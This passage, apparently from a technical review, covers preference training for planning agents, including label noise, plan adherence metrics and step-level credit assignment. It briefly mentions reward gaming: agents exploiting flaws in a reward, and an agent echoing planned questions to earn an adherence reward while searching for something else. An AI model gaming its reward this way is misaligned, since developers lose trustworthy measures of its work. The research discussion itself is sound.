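These corrections matter more for training than for choosing a single plan. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026), a study of automatic prompt optimisation, found that the candidate prompts from each search were practically equivalent, so picking the wrong one made little difference. If two equivalent plans scored differently by chance, DPO would still treat the higher-scoring one as fully preferred.

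### One run at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero to avoid repeated runs can give the wrong value for a plan. Suppose an executor that samples its actions starts with the fridge in 40% of runs and with the cabinets in 60%, and finds the apple in time only if it starts with the fridge. The plan's value is 0.4. At temperature zero, the executor always starts with the cabinets, so it scores 0 no matter how many times the run is repeated.

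Bjarnason and colleagues found a large difference of this kind for DeepSWE-preview, a coding model. With a minimal set of tools, it solved 31.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. For another model, Devstral-2, the two rates were nearly equal. Runs at temperature 0 still differed from one another, because rounding errors and the way servers batch requests can change a token. DeepSWE-preview's scores ranged from 18.2% to 21.4% in ten such repeats.

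If the agent will run at temperature zero in practice, its success at that setting is the right thing to measure. But one run per plan is still weak evidence about how to plan, because a trivial change in a plan's wording can alter an early token and change the rest of the run.

### Ties and the cost of more runs

Researchers often report two measures of repeated success. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all $k$ succeed. For a task with $c$ successes in $m$ runs, the estimates are

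$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{m-c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k},\qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k=\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}.$$

An agent that succeeds in seven of ten runs has a pass@5 of 100%, because any five of those runs include a success, but its pass^5 is 8%.

With a fuller set of tools, DeepSWE-preview had an average success rate of 34.4%. In five attempts per task, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once (pass@5) and 15.5% all five times (pass^5), so 37.4% had mixed results. If every task had the same 34.4% success rate, 87% would have mixed results. Newer agents are also inconsistent. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of operations research problems, an agent using DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 47 of 107 tasks at least once in three runs, but only 14 all three times.

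Plans usually tie on tasks that the executor always or never solves, so the preference pairs come mainly from tasks of medium difficulty. On very easy tasks, a single unlucky run may cause a plan to be rejected. On very hard tasks, a useful plan can be missed. For instance, a plan that raises the success rate from 1% to 10% has a 41% chance of at least one success in five runs and a 93% chance in 25.

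With a fixed number of runs, testing more plans means running each one fewer times. For example, a developer might have about 25 runs per task for the planner whose plans' success rates vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Running 25 plans once each leaves about a dozen tied for first, with an average true success rate of 0.52. Running two plans 12 times each scores them more reliably but leaves little choice, and the winner's true rate averages 0.53. Running five plans five times each does slightly better, at 0.55. The developer could also run every plan a few times, then use the remaining runs on those near the top and bottom.

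### What wrong labels do to training

Random errors partly cancel over many tasks. Suppose each preference pair contrasts two writing styles that have no effect on reward. With 100 pairs, chance typically moves a style's share of the chosen plans about 5 percentage points away from 50%. Under Pan and colleagues' formula, a share of 55% would multiply that style's weight by about seven at $\beta=0.1$. With 5,000 pairs, the share typically moves about 0.7 points, which would change the weight by a factor of about 1.3.

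Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, analyse labels that are each wrong with a known probability $\varepsilon$. They correct the DPO loss for this error rate and prove, for a simplified model with $d$ parameters and $n$ pairs, that the gap between the trained model's reward and the best possible one is at most of the order

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

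Keeping this bound constant takes about three times as many pairs when 21% of labels are wrong, seven times as many at 31%, and 25 times as many at 40%. At 50%, no amount of data is enough.

These error rates match the earlier example with success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, so the bound can be used to compare roughly how many runs each approach needs. After allowing for ties, getting as much information as one perfectly labelled pair provides takes about 26 runs in total with one run per plan, and about 37 with five runs per plan. A developer with plenty of tasks may therefore learn more by trying new tasks than by repeating runs, though repeats become more useful once there are no new tasks left.

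Ordinary DPO does not correct for wrong labels. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect by training Llama-3.2-3B on a dataset of chat answers with some of the labels reversed. A judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of the model before preference training in 85.4% of comparisons when the labels were unchanged, 80.4% when 20% were reversed, and 69.8% when 40% were reversed. DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks against their label, and many of these pairs are mislabeled. The paper's corrected loss gives such pairs little weight when the disagreement is large, and with it the win rate fell only from 90.8% to 85.6%.

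How much noise training can tolerate also depends on the data. Im and Li (2025) prove in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* that a model trained on feedback with random errors can still rank new pairs almost perfectly if good and bad examples are clearly different and there are enough of them. The amount of data required rises sharply as the two kinds overlap more. Plans for the same task often resemble each other, so they are closer to this harder case.

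Systematic label errors do much more damage than random ones. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares random label reversals with reversals that favour shorter answers. With the original labels, a small model trained with DPO ranked 63.3% of test pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Reversing 20% of labels at random lowered this only to 62.9%, but reversing 10% in favour of shorter answers lowered it to 51.7%.

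Bad luck in a run causes random error, while a grader that rejects every plan using a particular valid method causes systematic error. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied models trained against imperfect software tests and found that false passes clustered on particular tasks, so a low average error rate could hide tasks on which the tests were often wrong. Running the plans more times on those tasks would repeat the mistake and make the wrong label look more certain.

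## Whether the agent acts on its plan

More runs give a more precise average reward, but they don't show whether the agent did what its plan describes. Three questions need separate tests: whether the actions match the plan, whether a different plan would change the actions, and whether a different plan would change the reward.

An agent's actions can match its plan even when the plan made no difference. In an example from Li and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna had to choose a Paris hotel from a list. One plan was to check the ratings first, and the other, otherwise identical, was to check the prices first. The agent ran twice with each plan and once with no plan, and it looked up prices first all five times. Its actions matched the prices-first plan perfectly, but it would have done the same without that plan.

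### Do the actions match the plan?

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues analyse 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model read, edit and test code. They ran four models on SWE-bench Verified and on a few tasks from a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The standard plan has four phases: navigate to the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch. Seven other settings change this plan:

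- no plan at all
- no reproduction phase
- no validation phase
- extra phases for running the project's existing tests
- an extra phase for summarising the changes
- reproduction after the patch instead of before it
- the standard plan, repeated every five steps

A program assigns each action to a phase. On a sample of 320 actions, its labels agreed almost perfectly with those of two human annotators. The plan compliance score then combines three fractions:

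$$\text{compliance}=(C\cdot O\cdot F)^{1/3}.$$

Coverage, $C$, is the share of the plan's phases that appear in the run. Order, $O$, is the largest number of phases whose first appearances in the run follow the planned order, divided by the number of phases in the plan. Fidelity, $F$, is the number of phases in the plan divided by the number of distinct phases in the plan and run combined, so it falls below 1 when the agent adds phases of its own.

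One agent in the study read the code, patched it and submitted the patch without any tests, and it did not fix the bug. It covered two of the four phases in the right order and added none, so its coverage and order are both 0.5, its fidelity is 1, and its compliance is $0.25^{1/3}=0.63$. Another agent, which also failed to fix its bug, went through all four phases but wrote its reproduction test before it looked at the code. Three phases first appeared in the right order, so its order score is 0.75, and with no extra phases its compliance would be 0.91.

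The score doesn't depend on what happens within a phase, so an agent that reads the wrong file and patches the wrong function can still score 1.

Compliance with the standard plan varied by model. Devstral-small followed the phases in order but added others. DeepSeek-V3 added almost none but often skipped or reordered phases. DeepSeek-R1 complied least. GPT-5 mini usually skipped the reproduction test, especially on easier problems.

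Stricter measures check individual steps. Jia and colleagues instruct their adherence judge to count any omitted or unfinished step as a failure, even if it did not affect the final result. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule-based checker that counts a plan as followed only if every step it can match to an action appears in the run in the planned order. The run may include extra actions between those steps.

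A generic executor received the plans and picked one action at a time. The checker found that it kept to the plan in 22% to 27% of runs on ALFWorld, depending on the model, and in 28% to 45% on Mind2Web, a benchmark of website tasks. On SWE-bench, the rates were 24% and 25% for two models and 12% for a third. They were higher on WebArena, another website benchmark, at 42% to 68%.

Agents were less likely to follow longer plans in full. In ALFWorld, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven. Some decline is expected, because a plan counts as followed only if every step is carried out. However, the measured decline is steeper than it would be if an agent had an independent 85% chance of carrying out each step, in which case it would complete 44% of five-step plans and 32% of seven-step plans.

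These percentages are also uncertain because people often disagree about whether the agent followed its plan. Two annotators gave the same verdict on 71 of 100 ALFWorld runs, and Cohen's kappa was only 0.35. The checker agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. In one run, the plan was to take a pillow to the sofa and then look for a second one. The executor found both pillows on an armchair and tried to pick up the second before delivering the first, and it isn't obvious whether that breaks the plan.

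### Does changing the plan change the actions?

Devstral-small went through most of the standard phases in order even when Liu and colleagues removed the plan, so its high compliance is weak evidence that the plan guided it. The model also kept writing the reproduction test before the patch when the plan called for the opposite order.

But when the plan left out only the reproduction phase, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini wrote reproduction tests less consistently than with no plan at all. They apparently treated the omission as an instruction to skip that phase.

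Li and colleagues measured this kind of influence more precisely. They ran their paired A-first and B-first plans, which differ only in which record to read first, on 160 tasks. Let $a(\cdot)$ be the share of runs in which the agent reads record A first. Adding and subtracting the share without a plan, $a(\varnothing)$, gives

$$\underbrace{a(p_A)-a(p_B)}_{\text{switching priority}}=\underbrace{a(p_A)-a(\varnothing)}_{\text{A-first plan against no plan}}+\underbrace{a(\varnothing)-a(p_B)}_{\text{no plan against B-first plan}}.$$

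With GPT-5.6 Luna's retail shares from the earlier comparison (90.89% with the A-first plan, 84.90% with no plan and 0.26% with the B-first plan), the equation becomes, in percentage points,

$$90.63=5.99+84.64.$$

Luna already usually chose A, so the A-first plan could have raised A's share by at most 15.1 points. A developer who deleted that plan and saw a change of 6 points might conclude that plans have little effect on Luna's choices, even though the B-first plan reverses its choice almost every time. Li and colleagues call this mistake the default trap.

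The pattern held for two models on retail, airline and office-style tasks. Switching the priority changed the share of A-first runs by 67 to 99 points, while removing the A-first plan changed it by only 6 to 24. Removing the B-first plan changed the share of B-first runs by 49 to 100 points. A developer therefore has to try a plan that conflicts with what the agent would do anyway to find out whether the agent responds to its plan.

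These effects are on one early choice, and most of the plan's text may not contribute to them. On retail and airline tasks, the priority sentence alone shifted that choice by 87 to 100 points.

A plan's influence on later choices is harder to measure. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) replayed recorded ALFWorld runs to Llama-3.1-70B with and without the messages that contained the plan, and compared the model's internal states just before each action. The difference was 0.453 before the first action after the plan and 0.110 before the second, on a scale where 0 means the states point in the same direction.

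This drop doesn't prove the model stopped using the plan. After the first action, both versions of the history include the thought and action that the plan helped produce, so both contain some of the plan's content. The two histories also differ in length. With another model, Qwen3-32B, the difference grew over the run instead of shrinking.

### Does it change success?

Liu and colleagues found that Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 complied with the plan significantly more on the tasks they solved, while DeepSeek-V3 showed no clear difference. GPT-5 mini complied slightly more on the tasks it failed, though this could be chance. Task difficulty could also explain it, because GPT-5 mini skipped the reproduction test on easy problems, which it often solved anyway, and followed the plan more closely on hard ones.

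Changing the plan while keeping the tasks the same gives better evidence than comparing solved and unsolved tasks. Removing the standard plan lowered the success of all four models. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which usually work in a way that resembles the plan. It was much larger for the two DeepSeek models, even though they had followed the plan less closely. Without the plan, they made shorter attempts and often settled on a patch too early. The plan may have helped them by keeping them working longer, whether or not they carried out its steps.

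Following the plan can also cause a failure. Each model solved between 11 and 34 tasks only when it had no plan. Many of these differences were due to chance, and the range fell to between 4 and 16 after Liu and colleagues excluded tasks with inconsistent results. In the cases they inspected, the plan led the agent to write a reproduction test, but the test was wrong and the agent kept changing its patch to pass it. Without the plan, the agent skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. A possible explanation, according to Liu and colleagues, is that it had seen the solution in its training data.

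Agents often did worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan. GPT-5 mini's success fell sharply when the plan omitted validation, because it then submitted patches without finding and fixing their errors. DeepSeek-R1 did especially badly with incomplete plans, but much of this was due to malformed tool commands. It wrote them in 349 of the 497 tasks when the plan omitted reproduction, and in 413 when the plan merely asked for a summary at the end.

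Repeating the standard plan every five steps raised the success of all four models, but compliance with the planned phases improved only for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the other three. The reminders may have helped by stopping agents from exploring irrelevant parts of the code.

An agent that keeps its plan in view can still fail if it loses the rest of its history. When Mehta and Datta deleted all but the system prompt and the four most recent messages during ALFWorld runs, success fell from 56.7% to 22.0%. When they also kept the plan, success was 20.7%. The agent still needed its earlier observations, such as which cabinets it had already searched.

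A plan that strongly affects an agent's choices may have no visible effect on its success. Li and colleagues let agents finish 40 tasks, three times under each condition. Five of the nine combinations of tasks and model show the range of results:

| Tasks and model | Effect of switching priority on first choice (points) | Success, no plan | Success, A-first plan | Success, B-first plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
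| Retail, GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.3 | 80.0% | 77.8% | 75.6% |
| Airline, GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.9 | 61.5% | 66.7% | 59.0% |
| Airline, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 30.8% | 30.8% | 33.3% |
| Office-style, GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3 | 75.0% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Office-style, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 33.3 | 100.0% | 86.1% | 80.6% |

Compared with no plan, the plans changed success by −19.4 to +8.3 points across the nine combinations. The largest drop came in the last row, where the plans influenced the first choice the least. For the retail and airline tasks, every interval around the change included or touched zero. With only 13 to 15 tasks in each group, the study could have missed real benefits or harms.

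Success rate also does not measure how many tokens the agent uses. On airline tasks, the A-first plan did not change Gemini's success rate but raised its token use by 47.5%.

### Choosing a plan and carrying it out

A failed run may mean that the plan did not suit the task or that the executor did not carry it out. Oota and colleagues separate these causes with four executors, each built for one type of plan:

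- The predefined executor follows a fixed list of steps and never changes it.
- The sequential executor revises the remaining steps after each result.
- The hierarchical executor divides the task into subgoals and hands them to workers.
- The search executor tries several complete plans, each from a fresh start, and a language-model judge picks the best attempt.

Normally the model chooses the type of plan. In what Oota and colleagues call forced dispatch, every executor attempts every task, whatever type the model would have chosen. This produces a table with one row for each task $i$ and one column for each type $k$, in which $m_{i,k}$ is 1 if that executor solved the task and 0 otherwise. The average of a column is the success rate of always using one type. If the model would choose type $c(i)$ for task $i$, the success rate of its choices is

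$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_{i,c(i)},$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks. Calculating it requires no new runs, so differences between two ways of choosing come only from the choices.

With DeepSeek-V4's plans, the generic executor succeeded in 48.0% of ALFWorld tasks. When the model still chose the plan type but the matching executor carried out the plan, success rose to 72.1%. Using search for every task raised it to 91.8%. Changing the executor therefore added about 24 points, and changing the choice of plan type added about 20 more. Matching executors helped less on SWE-bench, where success rose from 36.0% to 41.5%, and did not help on WebArena, where it went from 47.2% to 46.0%.

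DeepSeek-V4's choices showed no sign of fitting the individual tasks. When Oota and colleagues randomly shuffled its choices among the ALFWorld tasks, the success rate was 74.5%, slightly above the 72.1% for its real choices. A perfect chooser, which picks a type that worked whenever one did, would have reached 95.3%. But running search three times solved 97.8% of tasks at least once, so most of this advantage could come from having several attempts.

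The large gains from search and hierarchical planning don't show how much the agent gained by sticking to its plan. Search has about three attempts per task. In a fair control, three attempts without a plan and the same judge reached only 52.6%, so extra attempts alone explain little of its lead. Still, search and hierarchical planning also make more calls to the model, and they organise the work differently. The predefined executor comes closest to a test of simply enforcing a plan:

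| Executor in ALFWorld, with DeepSeek-V4 | Plan steps completed | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, no plan | – | 44.0% |
| Generic, with plan | not measured this way | 48.0% |
| Predefined | 87% | 55.6% |
| Sequential | 100% | 63.3% |
| Hierarchical | 81% | 84.0% |
| Search | not comparable | 91.8% |

Enforcing a fixed list added 7.6 points for DeepSeek-V4 and only one point for Qwen3.6, while Gemma 4 rose from 15.3% to 51.5%. The table also shows that executors that completed more of their plans did not always solve more tasks. The sequential executor finished every step but solved fewer tasks than the hierarchical one, which left a fifth of its steps undone. On SWE-bench, the hierarchical executor completed only about 16% of its steps and still had the highest success rate.

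A plan's apparent quality is also a poor predictor of success here. A judge that saw only the goal, the tools and the plan gave DeepSeek-V4's plans for the generic executor an average of 2.84 out of 3. It scored the model's plans for search lower, even though they led to nearly twice the success. Within each setup, the correlation between a plan's score and success was at most 0.18, but most plans scored near the maximum, so there was little variation in scores to correlate with success.

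### Consequences for preference labels

A plan that the agent ignores can still become the chosen plan by chance, as in the earlier thought experiment. When the same executor tries both plans, more runs reduce this problem.

Extra runs help less when one label covers both a plan and its execution, as in PGPO's comparisons with an expert. In these comparisons, the expert's plan can be preferred because the expert executed the task better, even if the expert ignored the plan. PGPO's plan-following reward doesn't solve this, because it scores how promising the agent's next step is, not whether that step follows the plan.

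A plan can change what the agent does and still tie with another plan on reward. In Li and colleagues' retail tasks, the agent needs both records, so reading them in a different order usually leads to the same final database. Luna succeeded in 36 of 45 runs without a plan, 35 with the A-first plans and 34 with the B-first plans. An outcome label would favour the A-first plans by one run, although both kinds of plan did slightly worse than no plan. A tie would describe the reward more accurately, but it would hide that the plans almost completely reversed what the agent did first.

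### Is the average effect on reward enough?

One reply is that whether the agent follows the plan doesn't matter if the planner's only job is to raise the reward. A text that helps is worth using either way, as the DeepSeek models' results suggest. Some training methods work on this basis. *Plan Then Action* (2025) scores a plan for a reasoning problem by the average accuracy of several solutions that start from it. TraceLift, a method from *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), rewards a planner's reasoning for how much it improves a frozen executor's success compared with the executor's result without it. EAGLET, another planner-training method, also uses a no-plan baseline. TraceLift then weights its measured gain by a separate model's rating of the reasoning, so its reward doesn't depend only on the average effect.

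The reply is right for a developer who only wants a better prompt for one executor and can run it many times. But a person who approves a plan before an agent starts work needs the agent to follow that plan, and an average reward doesn't guarantee that it will.

Using a measure of adherence to keep only the runs in which the agent followed the plan can make a useless plan look good. Suppose that in half of all runs the apple is in the first place the executor looks, and the executor then carries out the rest of the plan and succeeds 90% of the time. In the other half it abandons the plan and succeeds 30% of the time. Its average success rate is 60%, the same as it would be without the plan, but the rate among runs that followed the plan is 90%. With GPT-5 mini the bias could run the other way, since it followed the plan more closely on harder problems.

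It is safer to compare all runs by the plan they received, as in intention-to-treat analysis, then use adherence to interpret the difference. Dividing the difference in success by the share of runs that followed the plan gives the effect in those runs. This calculation assumes that the plan has no effect when the executor doesn't follow it. The DeepSeek results cast doubt on that assumption, because those models benefited from a plan they often departed from. If a plan also helps by keeping the agent working, the calculation overstates the effect of following its steps.

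### Enforcing the plan or rewarding adherence

Developers can enforce a plan by building an executor that must carry out its steps. Rewards then depend more directly on the plan, which makes plans easier to compare. But a rigid executor cannot correct a mistake. If a plan sends the agent to the fridge for an apple that is on the table, a flexible executor looks elsewhere, while a rigid one fails and the plan gets a low score. That score is accurate for the rigid executor, but ranking plans by such scores may put them in the wrong order for a flexible one. Of the executors that Oota and colleagues tested, the sequential one is a reasonable compromise, since it acts on the current step but can revise the rest.

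The alternative is to train the executor to follow plans. *PilotRL* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains one model as both planner and executor in three stages. In the first, DeepSeek-V3 supplies the plans and gives each action 2 points if it fully complies with the current step, 1 if it partly complies and 0 if it doesn't. This score is added to rewards for the correct format and the final result. The second stage replaces the compliance score with a score for the quality of the model's own plans. The last stage keeps only the rewards for format and final result, so the model can depart from a plan without losing points.

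On six benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 70.4 after this training and 63.3 after ordinary reinforcement learning without plans. For Qwen3-8B, the averages were 69.8 and 67.0. The two methods differ in several ways, including the use of plans and the reward for their quality, so the comparison doesn't show how much the adherence score contributed. DeepSeek-V3 also simulated the environments during training and judged the final results, so an agent could score higher by learning to produce what that model rates highly.

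Permanently rewarding an agent for following its plan would teach it to persist with bad plans. Liu and colleagues recommend using compliance with plans to monitor agents and supervise training, but not as an objective to maximise. For example, a monitor could send the agent a reminder when it skips validation.

*Plan Before Search* (2026) limits the danger by rewarding adherence only when the final answer earns nothing. With $R_{\text{ans}}$ for the answer's reward, the total is

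$$R=R_{\text{ans}}+\mathbf{1}[R_{\text{ans}}=0]\,(\lambda_1 R_{\text{format}}+\lambda_2 R_{\text{plan}}),$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights. A search agent that departs from its plan and finds the right answer loses nothing, while one that fails can still earn something for working through its planned questions. The plan reward measures how many words each planned question shares with the agent's thoughts at that step. Above a set level of overlap it stays at its maximum, so the agent gains nothing more by copying the plan word for word. But the agent can still repeat a planned question in its thoughts and then search for something else. Comparing the plan with the searches themselves would be a better test of whether the agent acted on it.

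## Which parts of a plan earned the outcome

Even when an agent carries out its whole plan, the outcome reward is a single number for all the steps, so it doesn't show which ones helped. Credit assignment is the problem of dividing that reward among the steps. The fourth premise is that the credit goes to the steps that earned it.

### One label for every step

Suppose the apple is in the fridge, and a developer compares two invented plans:

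| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check the coffee machine | Search the cabinets in order |
| 2 | Open the fridge and look inside | Take the apple |
| 3 | Take the apple | Heat it in the microwave |
| 4 | Heat it in the microwave | Confirm that it is hot |
| 5 | Put it on the dining table | Put it on the dining table |

The executor succeeds in four of five runs with plan A and in one of five with plan B. Plan A does better because of its second step; its first step only wastes an action. Plan B's first step is why it does worse, but its fourth step is good advice, since a cold apple on the table gets no reward.

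DPO treats all of this text alike because its loss weights every token's log-probability equally. At the start of training with $\beta=0.1$, a small rise in the log-probability of any token in plan A lowers the loss by 0.05 times that rise, and the same rise for any token in plan B raises the loss by the same amount. Training therefore makes the planner more likely to send executors to the coffee machine and less likely to tell them to check that the apple is hot. For steps that both plans share, such as heating the apple, the increase from plan A and the decrease from plan B largely cancel.

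GRPO has the same limitation. It gives every token in an attempt the same score, as Zhang (2026) points out in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models. In a long task, the choice that decided the result therefore gets no more credit per token than a routine formatting step.

### When comparisons over many tasks correct the errors

If the coffee-machine step appears at random, it will be in losing plans as often as in winning ones, so its effects cancel over many tasks. The fridge step, which helps, stands out because it appears more often in winning plans.

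This fails when the useless step tends to accompany a useful one. Suppose each preference pair contains one plan with the fridge step and one without it, the plan with it wins 80% of the time, and the planner writes the coffee-machine step in 80% of plans that mention the fridge and 20% of the others. The coffee-machine step then appears in $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=68\%$ of chosen plans and only 32% of rejected ones, although it does nothing. Collecting more tasks would make the 68% estimate more precise but would not move it closer to 50%.

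A developer can isolate a step's effect by running the same plan with and without it, but this takes many runs. Detecting a difference between success rates of 0.6 and 0.4 took about 94 runs of each plan in the earlier example, so testing each step of a six-step plan at that precision would take seven versions and about 658 runs. Deleting a step also may not lower the success rate even when the action is necessary. If the task instruction already calls for a heated apple, the executor will heat it even without "heat the apple" in the plan. The test therefore measures how much it helped to write the step in the plan, which can be much less than how much the action mattered.

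Steps can also depend on each other. Suppose an executor succeeds in 20% of runs unless its plan includes both "look in the fridge" and "open closed containers", in which case it succeeds in 80%. Deleting either step lowers the success rate by 60 points, so the two losses add up to 120 points, twice the total gain. Shapley values, which come from game theory and which Zhang found in use for reasoning steps, avoid this double counting by averaging a step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be added to the plan. Here, each step gets 30 points. An exact calculation requires a result for every subset of steps, which means testing 64 versions of a six-step plan.

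### Scoring a step by finishing the task from it

A less resource-intensive approach scores the agent's actions within a run. IPR, the 2024 method that served as a baseline for PGPO, follows an expert trajectory and stops at each step. The agent receives the history up to that point, chooses its own next action and completes the task. An action's score is the average outcome reward when an agent finishes the task several times from the point just after that action. The expert's continuation and the agent's then form a preference pair.

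*Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the scoring with the task of putting a clean apple in the fridge. After washing the apple at the sink, the agent opens the fridge and puts the apple inside in two of three continuations, so the score is 0.67. In the third, it does not open the door and never completes the task.

Zhang proves that if two actions start from the same restored state, and the runs that follow use the same agent, step limit and reward, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of the effect of choosing one action over the other. Restoring the state means restoring the environment as well as the text. A developer can do this in a simulated kitchen, but a live website may have changed since the first run.

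Logs alone can be much less informative. Suppose an agent sometimes starts with the fridge and sometimes with the cabinets, depending on something the log doesn't record, and always succeeds. Perhaps the fridge would have worked every time, while the cabinets would have failed whenever the agent chose the fridge, or perhaps the reverse is true. Both cases produce the same log, so we can't tell which starting place works better, let alone by how much. Zhang uses an example of this form to prove that no method can determine which is better from the text, actions and outcomes alone.

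Restoring the state solves this problem, but the scores are still noisy when there are only a few continuations. If the expert checks one empty cabinet and the agent checks another, the two actions may be equally good, but they will often get different scores by chance, and each difference can become a preference label.

This may explain a negative result from Cao and colleagues. They added IPR's step-level rewards to PGPO, and the combination, PGPO+, performed worse than PGPO. When they inspected the new training data by hand, they found more pairs, but some were ambiguous. They suggest that such pairs could lead the agent to exploit flaws in the reward, and conclude that it is still hard to determine what an intermediate step contributed.

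Step-level scores also add little in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-7B with both IPR and ETO, which compares whole trajectories. IPR averaged 63.8 and ETO 63.5 over ALFWorld, WebShop and InterCode-SQL, a benchmark in which agents answer questions by querying a database. With the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the scores were 55.5 and 55.4. Generating IPR's step-level data for ALFWorld with the smaller model took about 750,000 calls to the model, compared with 30,000 for ETO.

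### Comparing groups of actions

A single action is often too small a unit to judge. To fetch an apple from the fridge, an agent has to go to the fridge, open the door and take the apple, and the first two actions earn nothing without the third. Gao and colleagues therefore propose Hierarchical Preference Learning (HPL), which adds comparisons between short groups of actions. These groups are also closer in size to a step of a plan.

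HPL divides each expert trajectory into groups in one of four ways:

- **Fixed number:** three groups of equal length.
- **Fixed size:** three actions per group.
- **Uncertainty:** a new group starts wherever the agent is unusually unsure what to do next, which means that the entropy of its action distribution is in the top 20%.
- **Meaning:** GPT-4o reads the trajectory and divides it into subtasks, such as finding an object or using an appliance.

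For each expert group, the agent starts from the same point and takes the same number of actions. A frozen copy of the agent then finishes the task five times from the end of each group, and the average reward is the group's score. This is fairer than comparing an expert's full attempt with the agent's, because the same agent finishes the task in both cases. The final loss adds the supervised loss on expert trajectories and three DPO losses, for whole trajectories, single steps and groups.

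HPL also introduces the group pairs in a set order. It sorts them into a three-by-three grid by group length and the gap between the two groups' scores. Training starts with short groups and large gaps, where it is clearest which group is better. The second phase adds short groups with medium gaps and medium-length groups with large gaps, and the third uses all nine cells.

| Average score | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
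|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 52.0 | 60.9 |
| ETO (whole trajectories) | 55.4 | 63.5 |
| IPR (single steps) | 55.5 | 63.8 |
| HPL, fixed number | 58.5 | 65.2 |
| HPL, fixed size | 56.7 | 66.3 |
| HPL, uncertainty | 57.0 | 66.9 |
| HPL, meaning | 59.4 | 67.3 |

All four versions beat both ETO and IPR. The gains are largest in ALFWorld, where the 7B model's success rate in unfamiliar rooms was 84.1% using HPL with grouping by meaning, compared with 78.1% using IPR. On WebShop, the same version improved the average reward by only one point.

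How HPL divides the trajectory seems to matter less than dividing it at all. With the 7B model, grouping actions by meaning scored 0.35 points higher than grouping them by uncertainty, which is less than the variation between repeated training runs. In familiar ALFWorld rooms, cutting the trajectory every three actions did better than having GPT-4o divide it.

The order of training matters too. Without the ordering, the 7B model's average fell from 67.8 to 65.3 in one set of runs, a drop of more than half of HPL's lead over IPR. The 1.5B model's average fell by 1.2 points, about a third of the lead. The benefit of starting with large gaps is consistent with Cao and colleagues' suggestion that ambiguous pairs may have hurt PGPO+, though neither experiment tested that explanation. But HPL also uses single-step pairs, and removing them lowered its scores, so step-level comparisons are not always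 harmful.

### HPL's account of bias and variance

Gao and colleagues explain the gains as a compromise between two kinds of error. A whole trajectory gives one comparison, while a trajectory of $T$ actions gives about $T/k$ comparisons between groups of length $k$, and averaging over more comparisons reduces the variance. The price is bias, because a short group leaves out what happens later. With $\gamma$ as a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and $R_{\max}$ as the largest possible reward, they bound this bias by

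$$\frac{2\beta R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^{k}.$$

The bound shrinks as groups get longer. According to their proposition, a suitable $k$ keeps the bias below any chosen level $\epsilon$ and reduces the variance by a factor of order $T/\log(1/\epsilon)$ compared with both whole trajectories and single steps.

The guarantee doesn't usefully apply to these experiments. It requires $\gamma$ to be below 1, but the environments give a single reward at the end, so $\gamma$ should be close to 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, a maximum reward of 1 and HPL's $\beta$ of 0.3, keeping the bias below 0.1 would take groups of 637 actions. Even with $\gamma=0.9$ it would take groups of 39, and ALFWorld tasks in this study end after 30 actions. The proof also assumes that groups from one trajectory are independent, although each group starts where the previous one ended. It leaves out the rewards that follow a group,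 but HPL's scores include them because an agent finishes the task each time. The idea of sharing noise over several actions may still be right, but the evidence for it comes from the scores in the table.

### Separate credit for subgoals and actions

*HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives subgoals and actions different amounts of credit within the same run. At every turn, the agent decides whether to keep or switch its current subgoal, writes out the subgoal and then chooses an action. The subgoals form a plan that the agent writes as it goes. One model makes all three decisions, and it learns through reinforcement learning instead of from preference pairs.

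A second model, called a critic, learns to predict the final reward. It makes two kinds of prediction. $V_H(s)$ is the expected reward in situation $s$ when the agent is about to choose a new subgoal, and $V_L(s,o)$ is the expected reward when it is already working on subgoal $o$. Each switch starts a new segment of the run. If segment $k$ begins in situation $s_k$ and brings rewards $r_k$, then, leaving out discounting, the progress made in that segment is

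$$\delta_k=r_k+V_H(s_{k+1})-V_H(s_k).$$

The credit for choosing the subgoal adds up the progress in this segment and all later ones, with less weight on later segments:

$$\hat A_k^{\text{subgoal}}=\delta_k+\lambda\,\delta_{k+1}+\lambda^2\,\delta_{k+2}+\dots$$

The credit for an action counts rewards only up to the end of its segment. In the simplest version, it is the reward from that action to the end of the segment, plus $V_H(s_{k+1})$, minus $V_L(s,o)$ at the time of the action. The decision to switch gets credit when choosing a new subgoal has a higher estimated value than continuing with the old one.

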